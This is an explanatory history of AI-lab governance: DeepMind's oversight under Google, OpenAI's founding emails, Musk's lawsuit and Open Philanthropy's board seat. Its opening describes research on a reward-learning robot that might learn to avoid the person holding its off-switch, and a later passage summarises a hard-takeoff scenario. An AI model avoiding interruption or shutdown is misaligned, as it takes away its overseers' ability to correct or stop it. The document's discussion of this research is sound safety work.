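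In the paper, the researchers looked for ways to let people interrupt a machine that learns from rewards without teaching it to prevent the interruption or seek it out. For example, a warehouse robot might earn a point for every box it moves. If a person switches it off whenever it goes near a staircase, it misses out on points each time. It might learn to stay away from the stairs, as its owner wants, but it might equally learn to stay away from the person with the switch.

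MIRI had worried for years about machines that resist human control, so it had good reason to host the paper. By 2016, a DeepMind scientist was working on one of the rationalists' central problems with a researcher from a closely related institute. This is good evidence that the two groups shared a research interest, but it does not prove that MIRI set DeepMind's agenda, since MIRI could have hosted the paper without funding or suggesting it.

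Joint research also brings a different kind of influence from a board seat. Armstrong could help DeepMind work out how to make a machine safe to switch off, but he had no say in whether Google would do so.

### How Google governs the lab now

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that Google's computing resources would back the combined team and speed up progress (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis became head of the team and gained more researchers and computing power, but the merger also made the old plans for independence much harder to revive. Google would previously have lost a research subsidiary in a spinout, but after the merger it would have lost a large part of its own AI staff and Gemini, the family of models behind its chatbot.

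Hassabis ran the merged lab for a little over three years. On 5 August 2026 he announced that he was giving up daily management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in the memos in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would be in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app.

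Hassabis's title of chair does not appear to give him much power. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) notes that the lab traditionally had no chairman separate from its executives. In the memos, his job is to advise Kavukcuoglu and other leaders, and to work with Pichai on strategy for AGI. Neither memo mentions a board for him to chair or a right to block decisions. He may still be very influential, since Pichai would presumably hesitate to ignore a Nobel laureate who founded the lab, but that influence depends on Pichai's willingness to listen.

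People at the company disagree about what the change means. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not get the title of chief executive. Some employees saw this as a further loss of influence for the lab, according to *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026). In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers described it as a shift of power from London to Google's Californian headquarters, and one called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

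Hassabis may well have wanted to go. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had never got much satisfaction from being a technology executive. If so, his move is poor evidence that Google plotted to bring the lab under control. It still matters for oversight because, after the talks failed in 2021, the main remaining safeguard was that one of the people who had asked for limits on Google was running the lab, and he now advises the person who runs it.

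Google has also reversed an earlier decision about where some of its responsibility staff work. In April 2024 it moved responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbyists. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* says the move raised fears about the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats.

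Google argued in 2024 that such staff should sit near the people building the models. By that reasoning, the 2026 move makes their job harder, although the two groups may not contain the same people and a team can do good work from another department.

Google has faced a dispute much like the imaginary one over an army contract. In February 2025 it dropped its 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. The employees had no vote and could only try to persuade him.

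Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for over two years, tried persuasion for months and sought the support of Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He resigned in June, naming the Pentagon deal as the trigger. His case suggests that hiring people who worry about AI does not give them control over its use. But a nine-member board might also have approved the contract if its independent members had decided that a democratic government should have the technology.

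Some of DeepMind's London staff began seeking union recognition in May 2026, after the Pentagon deal. Google declined to grant it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. In those talks, the two sides have disagreed about which employees the union would represent. A recognised union could negotiate over working conditions, but it would not automatically gain a veto over contracts or new models.

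The 2014 agreement may soon matter more than it did when the founders signed it. In his August memo, Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand", but he did not mention the ethics board that was supposed to control it. If the agreement is still in force and its board is the one Hassabis described to staff in 2021, control of DeepMind's AGI would pass to a body made up mostly of Google executives.

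## What part did rationalist ideas and funders play in founding OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. The two most prominent were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Neither came from the rationalist community, but by the middle of 2015 both shared its central worry, that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Musk's later lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, so OpenAI's beginnings are much better documented than DeepMind's. The emails show that the founders took the danger seriously and put a lot of effort into competing with Google for researchers.

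### The Puerto Rico conference

Eleven months before OpenAI's launch, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped found, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015), the goal was to find research that would increase AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls, so the organisers brought AI builders from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics. They admitted no journalists, barred people from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission, and kept the event quiet until it was over. It is unclear who paid for the conference.

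Musk and all three of DeepMind's founders attended the Puerto Rico meeting, as did academics such as Margaret Boden and Thomas Dietterich, who had worked on AI since long before LessWrong existed. The Future of Life Institute's list of participants, *The Future of AI* (2015), also includes Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on interruptible machines with a DeepMind scientist a year later. The Singularity Institute had spent years discussing the danger mostly with sympathisers and investors, but in Puerto Rico mainstream researchers discussed it too.

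By mid-January, many leading researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial. On the 15th, Musk announced a $10 million donation for such research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre for existential risk, described Musk as one of its advisers and said that most of the money would pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and policy.

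The Future of Life Institute ran the programme and planned to give out about $6 million in the first round. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains why Open Philanthropy, which had worked closely with the institute on the proposals, added its own money. Fortune (2015) reported in July that 37 research groups had shared $7 million, which suggests that Open Philanthropy contributed around $1 million. The joint fund also gave £1 million to CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), that grant would make the Oxford institute the largest in the world working on responses to smarter-than-human AI.

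By the summer of 2015, Musk was funding research at institutes close to the rationalists, alongside the largest funder in effective altruism. The grants show that he knew the people who worried about AI risk and trusted them with millions of dollars, though they were not a tie to OpenAI, which did not exist yet. But when he decided to back a laboratory, he started a new one with Altman.

### How the worry reached Musk and Altman

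Rationalist ideas reached Musk and Altman most clearly through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book arguing that superintelligent AI should be feared. Its author, Nick Bostrom, was the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute. Both men read the book and met Bostrom at least once in 2015, and the book was part of the reason for Musk's $10 million donation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worked on the same problem for years, so *Superintelligence* took many of the rationalists' arguments to people who might never have read LessWrong.

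By Mallaby's account, Musk had already heard the argument from Hassabis too, who told him that an AI could follow human colonists to Mars. Musk himself gives most of the credit for OpenAI to Larry Page. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI exists because Page did not seem to take AI safety seriously enough when they talked late into the night at Page's house, where Musk used to stay. At a party the two men argued about whether machines might replace humanity, and Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans.

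Musk told the Carlson story years later, after he had fallen out with both Google and OpenAI, and it presents him as the defender of the human race. The emails from 2015 and 2016 confirm that he feared what Google might do with AGI, but not that Page's attitude was the cause. He might have found another reason to think he should be in charge of AGI.

There is less evidence about how Altman became interested in the subject. He wrote blog posts about AGI in 2015. He has since said that Yudkowsky influenced the decision to start OpenAI, but the founders' emails from 2015 do not mention Yudkowsky.

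### From Altman's first email to the launch

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If somebody was going to build it anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit that would make the technology belong to the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

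This is the builders' argument in brief, and it depends mostly on the premise that nobody can stop AI development. Altman gave no evidence for that premise in the email, and Musk did not ask for any.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would start with seven to ten people and aim to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar (the founder of eBay) and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

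Altman was therefore proposing to give Moskovitz, effective altruism's most important donor, one of five votes over the use of AGI. That would have been a much stronger tie than any grant. But Altman gave no reason for choosing him. Gates and Omidyar were also technology billionaires who gave away large sums, and Altman may simply have wanted people rich enough not to be tempted. By November he had a different plan, which no longer named Moskovitz. Altman, Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders.

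Under the November plan, the lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, a rule that would have pleased the rationalists. The researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. DeepMind's founders had to negotiate with Google for outside oversight, but Altman could write the rules before the lab had an owner who could object. He did not say who would decide whether a technology was dangerous enough to go to the board.

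### The billion-dollar commitment

Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the first researchers, sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 22 November. Musk thought the figure of $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment instead. He wrote that he would "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

OpenAI raised about 14% of the $1 billion Musk wanted to announce. According to Fortune (2024), the company says that as a non-profit it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in total. Musk's own gifts came to $38 million, paid through an intermediary, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Taken literally, his promise to cover the shortfall would have cost him about $900 million. But he made it in an email about publicity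 and set no deadline, and the early lab had only a few dozen salaries to pay and could not have spent $1 billion on them.

It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the money came from people with ties to the rationalists, because the other donors are grouped together. The figures also include donations made after the founding. The $90 million probably includes the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, granted in 2017. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied up to a third of what the other donors gave, but only after OpenAI was already operating.

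Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first big investor, was also close to OpenAI's beginnings. In his June email, Altman mentioned that Thiel was a part-time partner at Y Combinator and by then "very involved" there, so the two were working together while Altman planned a rival to DeepMind. As with DeepMind, this connects OpenAI to a patron of the Singularity Institute, though not necessarily to the Institute's ideas.

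### What the founders wanted

Fear of unsafe AGI appears in the emails from the start. In his first message, Altman asks whether humanity can avoid building AI at all, which suggests he wanted more than to start a company. But he was also trying to win over Musk, who had just given $10 million for safety research, so he had good reason to stress safety whatever he believed. His later rule about dangerous technology is better evidence that he was sincere, since it would have restricted him as well.

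The evidence of rivalry with Google is even stronger. Altman named Google as the company to beat in his first email, and Musk returned to the subject repeatedly. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This rivalry is hard to separate from fear of AGI, since Musk thought AGI would be dangerous partly because Hassabis might control it. DeepMind's ethics board was secret, so few outsiders could have known how hard Hassabis was trying to limit any one company's control of AGI.

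Brockman and Sutskever later applied the same reasoning to Musk. In an email from the negotiations over OpenAI's future, they said they shared his concern that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They risked the goodwill of their most famous donor by saying this, which is probably the best evidence in the emails that some of the founders meant what they said about the concentration of power.

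Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. OpenAI gave each member of the founding team an extra $100,000 a year, which brought their salaries to $275,000, along with a little Y Combinator stock. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. The mission therefore helped OpenAI recruit, but only among people who cared about it, some of whom took large pay cuts. Legg had warned in 2011 that wider concern about AI might start an arms race among companies or governments, and four years later his company, DeepMind, was bidding for staff against a non-profit that existed because of that concern.

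There is less sign of commercial ambition in 2015. Altman wanted the researchers to have "startup-like compensation", but proposed paying it in Y Combinator stock so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk thought this made their incentives unclear. He suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it, which is roughly what OpenAI later became. Money began to matter more as the cost of computing rose. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing in return for $10 million, publicity and feedback. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the founders had realised by early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars. That July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware might cost less than $10 billion.

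OpenAI published that timeline to defend itself against Musk, so it has an interest in showing that the need for money came from the research. The Microsoft terms are a useful check because they were written at the time. They show that less than a year after it opened, OpenAI was looking for a rich technology company to supply its computing.

### The rationalists' objections

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander published a long criticism on Slate Star Codex, and the Future of Life Institute ran it as a guest post. He objected to OpenAI's openness. Musk and Altman wanted to spread AI as widely as possible so that no one company or person could dominate everyone else. Brockman later said more precisely that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

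Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, granted that making AI open made sense if AI improved gradually, because the main question would then be who controlled it. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from weak to overwhelmingly powerful almost at once. In his example, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. Nothing could keep such a machine in check, because every other AI would still be only as smart as a cow.

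Openness would then help whoever was least careful. Suppose one lab is two years ahead of everyone else and needs one of those years to make its system safe. It can take that year and still finish first if it keeps its methods secret, but if it has published everything, a careless group with enough computers can skip the safety work and win. This argument assumes that takeoff will be fast and that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If either assumption is wrong, the case for secrecy is weaker, and Musk's worry about one company having all the power becomes more important.

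The objection reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned him that making AI open might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied in less than an hour. He summarised the argument accurately and conceded much of it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, he said, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

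This is the most direct evidence that a rationalist argument reached the people running OpenAI, but the argument probably did not change their plans. Despite the lab's name, the founders had reached part of Alexander's conclusion before he published it. Altman had told Musk in June that they would keep discussing what to make open, and his November rule already allowed the board to hold back dangerous technology. They did not keep this view entirely private, since in March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a magazine that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

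The rationalists and their allies did not all side with Alexander. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged that more openness would mostly do good in the short term. He thought the longer term was harder to assess, and that the answer might depend on whether the aim was to benefit only people alive now or all future generations as well. People alive now have reason to want the benefits of AI soon, but someone who counts every future generation equally should care much more about whether it arrives safely than when.

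A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, because the two now had to race. It added that OpenAI made it easier for others to join the race by publishing its results. Unlike Alexander's objection, the argument about racing would keep most of its force if OpenAI stopped publishing, because DeepMind would still have a rival.

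### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after his co-founders rejected his proposal to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by making OpenAI part of Tesla. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking an understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit devoted to the public good. According to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of a 2025 restructuring. That restructuring had turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

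The founding emails support both sides of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Drafts of the launch announcement described OpenAI as a non-profit with no obligation to make money for investors, and Altman had promised Musk that a foundation would own the technology. But in November 2015, Musk suggested pairing an ordinary company with a non-profit. In a later email quoted by Fortune, he told his colleagues, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI's lawyers argued that no binding agreement had ever required it to remain purely a non-profit, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

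Musk was willing to run a for-profit OpenAI, so he can't easily claim that he thought a for-profit structure was itself a betrayal. But that doesn't mean he agreed to the one Altman built. And if OpenAI had obligations to the public as a charity, one donor's inconsistency would not remove them.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. Musk said he had only understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation in 2023. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict, so the court never ruled on the merits of his claims.

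Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis of the case, explains why the verdict leaves the founding promises unresolved. Under the verdict form, jurors who found that a claim was filed too late did not need to consider whether OpenAI had broken its trust. Musk therefore had some grounds to complain that he lost on a "technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury did not rule on that either.

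Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge had set other claims aside for a second phase, so he could not appeal until she declared the May ruling final or the rest of the case ended. On 19 May he asked her to declare it final. According to Mondaq, she had not granted the request by mid-August and he had not filed an appeal. No report of an appeal had emerged by December 2026. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit that summer concerns a separate suit over trade secrets.

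The rest of the case concerns competition between companies. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted rivals' access to investors, technology and computing power, and OpenAI has counterclaimed. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate, NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports. Another suit by Musk's companies accuses OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September. The suit is due before a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

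## What did Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI buy?

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant bought a vote on OpenAI's board and regular access to the lab's leaders, but no public evidence shows that either changed a decision. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI's launch. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined the board and stayed until 2021. The deal is unusually well documented because Open Philanthropy published the terms, its reasons and its conflicts of interest.

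### The terms and the reasoning

Open Philanthropy (2017) offered $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky and one other director, whom the funder did not name, would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week. He expected to argue for more research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

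OpenAI originally approached Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant for general support instead. In doing so, it gave up the control over spending that a safety research grant would have allowed, but the board seat that came with the grant gave Karnofsky a say in how the whole lab was run.

Open Philanthropy wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to any lab outside universities and government that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, while a third company, Vicarious, published too little for it to judge. Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI was much more likely to offer a donor a board seat.

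Open Philanthropy then argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading lab would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. Nobody could say in 2017 which line of safety research would matter ten years later, it reasoned, but a funder that already worked closely with a leading lab could wait and respond to whatever happened.

When OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy disagreed with its emphasis on distributing AI broadly. Scott Alexander's essay against openness is one of the three sources Open Philanthropy listed for the grant. By 2017, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's views had moved closer to its own, and it knew of no clear remaining disagreements. It still expected some to appear, and considered the two organisations' different starting assumptions a reason to work together.

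This reasoning better explains why OpenAI mattered than why one director could steer it. Open Philanthropy partly answered that objection by saying it would pay a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect. On that view, the grant could have been a sensible bet even if it achieved nothing. But almost any outcome is consistent with such a bet, so the funder's reasoning is little help to outsiders judging the grant afterwards.

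### Was $30 million a lot of money?

The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced, but more than a fifth of what OpenAI says donors actually gave it as a non-profit. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent a little over $30 million in total that year. One instalment of the grant could have paid for nearly a third of that.

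The grant was also large for Open Philanthropy, at about three times what it later recommended for MIRI in 2019 and 2020 combined. This is partly because Open Philanthropy disliked supplying too much of any one organisation's budget, which limited its grants to small safety groups with few other donors more than its grant to OpenAI, which had several rich ones.

The blogger Hoffman (2017) disagreed with people who took the 3% figure to mean that the board seat was a bargain. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he argued that if OpenAI was taking so little money, it must want something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that someone deciding a year later where to give money for AI safety would see this and conclude that the experts trusted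 OpenAI.

Hoffman's readers objected that OpenAI had famous founders and all the staff it wanted, so it hardly needed a charity to vouch for it. One also pointed out that pledged money isn't necessarily available to spend, and that $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman replied that this would make things worse, because Open Philanthropy would then have substantially expanded a lab he believed was increasing the danger.

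The later figures support the reader who doubted the pledge. Hoffman's argument about endorsement depends on the money being trivial to OpenAI, which it wasn't. That leaves his second complaint, that the grant helped a dangerous lab grow.

Moskovitz answered that complaint in comments on an effective altruist forum, after rereading some of the messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised more and created its for-profit company earlier. He thought other early donors might instead have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at effectively zero, and hoped that the grant had slowed the lab down slightly.

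Moskovitz is clearly right that the grant did not create OpenAI, but the rest is less certain. Musk left the board in February 2018 having given only a small part of what he had offered, so OpenAI could not count on its original backers. If it had needed to raise money a year earlier, with less research to show investors, it might have raised less or accepted worse terms. Moskovitz is also judging a grant made with his own money.

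### The people who shared a house

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who would help to oversee their work at OpenAI. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Disclosing these relationships was much better than hiding them, because readers could allow for possible bias and OpenAI's other directors would know when to question Karnofsky's judgement. But the disclosure does not show how much the relationships affected the decision. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Their opinion of the lab was reasonable, and Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety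 organisations, but it did not say whether the two had advised on this grant.

Open Philanthropy counted some of these connections in the grant's favour. It expected the "informal relationships" between the two staffs to help them communicate, and that phrase presumably included the household. Sharing a home probably made it easier to talk frankly, but it could also have made it harder for Karnofsky to tell a friend that the friend's team wasn't doing good enough work.

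The stronger remedy is recusal, in which a person with a conflict takes no part in the decision. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that governs safety across the company. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will now recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government loses his expertise on those questions, but nobody has to wonder whether he is favouring OpenAI.

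Karnofsky could not easily have done the same. His housemate Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, almost exactly the years Karnofsky served on the board. If Karnofsky had stepped aside whenever Christiano's work came up, he would have had little left to do on safety, which was the reason for having him there.

Disclosures also go out of date. The 2017 disclosure couldn't have mentioned that Daniela Amodei would later work at OpenAI too, or that Karnofsky would have a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her, as he has since said. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he called worry about his family's stake in Anthropic "totally legitimate" and said that people should weigh his arguments rather than simply trust him. They can do that with an interview, but board discussions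 are private, so outsiders who know about a director's conflict of interest still can't check whether it affected him.

### Four years on the board

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* pieces together the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. The table's last column shows how many other directors had to agree with Karnofsky for him to win a simple majority.

| Date | Directors | Allies Karnofsky needed |
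|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| After Musk left in February 2018 | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| End of 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| End of 2020 | 8 | 4 |
| From May 2021 | 9 | 4 |

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who ran the lab, were directors for the whole period. For a few weeks in early 2018 they held at least three of the board's four or five votes and could have outvoted Karnofsky on anything. By the end of 2020 the other five directors, including Karnofsky, were outsiders. He could then have outvoted the three managers, but only if every other outsider had voted with him.

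A director can also influence a company by asking questions, and Karnofsky's weekly visits would have given him plenty of opportunity to do so. The only public description of what he did with it comes from Moskovitz, who said that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. That is vague, and Moskovitz admitted that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. He added that it is hard to establish what difference any director makes. Some real achievements may well be confidential, but outsiders can't tell whether there were any.

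Directors can't ask about things they don't know of, so they depend on managers to tell them. Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. In a video deposition, she said she was used to the board not being informed about things, the Daily Journal reported. ChatGPT launched a year after Karnofsky left, and he may have known more in the earlier years, when the lab was small and he was often in the building. But if managers could launch their most important product without telling the board, a board seat was worth less than it appeared.

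The biggest change of Karnofsky's term came in March 2019, when OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board, including Karnofsky, stayed in charge. OpenAI could now raise more than any charity would give, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The new company made a board seat more important, since the directors now controlled a business with outside investors. It also reduced Open Philanthropy's leverage as a donor. If Open Philanthropy had stopped paying in 2017, OpenAI would have lost funding equal to nearly a third of a year's spending, but two years later it could have replaced that money easily.

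Karnofsky's vote on the change is not public. He may have opposed it, accepted it because research had become so expensive, or helped design it. In the 2025 interview he said that around 2020 he had been keen on unusual governance structures, because they could let an AI company sacrifice profit and would be hard to undo. A cap on profits under a non-profit board fits that description, so he probably did not fight it very hard, but this is only a guess from remarks he made six years later.

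While Karnofsky was on the board, a senior scientist and other researchers asked the directors to remove Altman, failed, and left to form Anthropic, according to the New York Times report that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. The Times relied on three unnamed people. If they were right, Karnofsky sat on a board that turned down people who were about to start a company with his wife. He may have recused himself or argued for either side, but the researchers' personal connection to him did not get Altman removed.

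### Who chose Helen Toner?

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to launch Anthropic. OpenAI made no announcement, and the exact date is unknown. Anthropic began work earlier that year, so he was probably on OpenAI's board for some months while his wife was helping to build a competitor.

Toner joined the board on 8 September. Between October and November, OpenAI replaced Karnofsky's name with hers on its website. She worked on AI policy at Georgetown University but had previously worked for Open Philanthropy. She resigned from the board in late 2023, after voting to dismiss Altman (Hetzner, 2024). If Open Philanthropy had the right to fill the seat, it bears some responsibility for that vote.

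Loeber thinks Karnofsky picked Toner to succeed him on OpenAI's board, because the two had worked together, the dates match and the seat seemed to be permanent. The first two reasons are sound, but the third is doubtful. Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of the grant that Karnofsky would join the board, and mentioned no right to name a successor. A reader of Loeber's timeline replied that the arrangement lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not imposed her. Karnofsky told the podcaster Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that the grant had secured a seat "for a few years".

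If the board seat came with the three years of funding, any claim to it ended in about March 2020. Karnofsky stayed for more than a year after that, presumably because the other directors were happy to keep him. Most likely, he recommended Toner, or at least spoke well of her, and the board made the choice. Open Philanthropy had influence over the succession through personal connections, but there is no sign that it controlled the decision.

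### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' case

Karnofsky defended the grant in his conversation with Patel, published in January 2023. He accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had done more harm than good. He thought it took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place, and said it had set some important precedents. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's record, since much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in the lab's "early decision making".

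His last point is his best, because a director who helps shape a young organisation can have a lasting effect even if he leaves after four years. But it would be more convincing if he had named a decision that went differently because he was there.

Critics within effective altruism reply that the grant mainly lent OpenAI credibility. In their view, it signalled to people worried about AI risk that OpenAI was a good place to work, and some of them then spent years making its models more capable. The labour of a few dozen gifted researchers could easily be worth more than $30 million. The argument is plausible but hard to test. OpenAI already employed Amodei and Christiano before the grant, so it could recruit such people without Open Philanthropy's help, and nobody has shown how many later recruits joined because of the grant.

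Other critics think the price was fair and the mistake was to lose the seat. If OpenAI was going to be as important as Open Philanthropy predicted, a vote on its board would become more valuable every year. Open Philanthropy secured that vote for only a few years and gave it to a director who was about to marry into a senior employee's family. When the family founded a rival, he had to leave the board, so the relationships that were supposed to help the partnership also ended it. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic in 2017, but people often leave one lab to start another, and Open Philanthropy could have chosen a director who didn't live with any of OpenAI's staff.

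Karnofsky later told 80,000 Hours that he had become less positive about unusual governance structures because they can go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash, although he did not think they were useless. He was talking about AI companies in general and did not withdraw his defence of the grant.

### What evidence would show that the seat mattered?

The minutes of OpenAI's board meetings from 2017 to 2021 would be the best place to look for evidence that Karnofsky's seat made a difference. The records would have to show that OpenAI was about to do one thing, that he argued against it, and that the board then did another. A recorded objection alone would prove only that he tried. Successive drafts of the 2019 agreement with investors would be particularly useful. If an early draft let investors overrule the non-profit and a later one removed that power after Karnofsky complained,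 there would be a strong case that the grant was worth the money.

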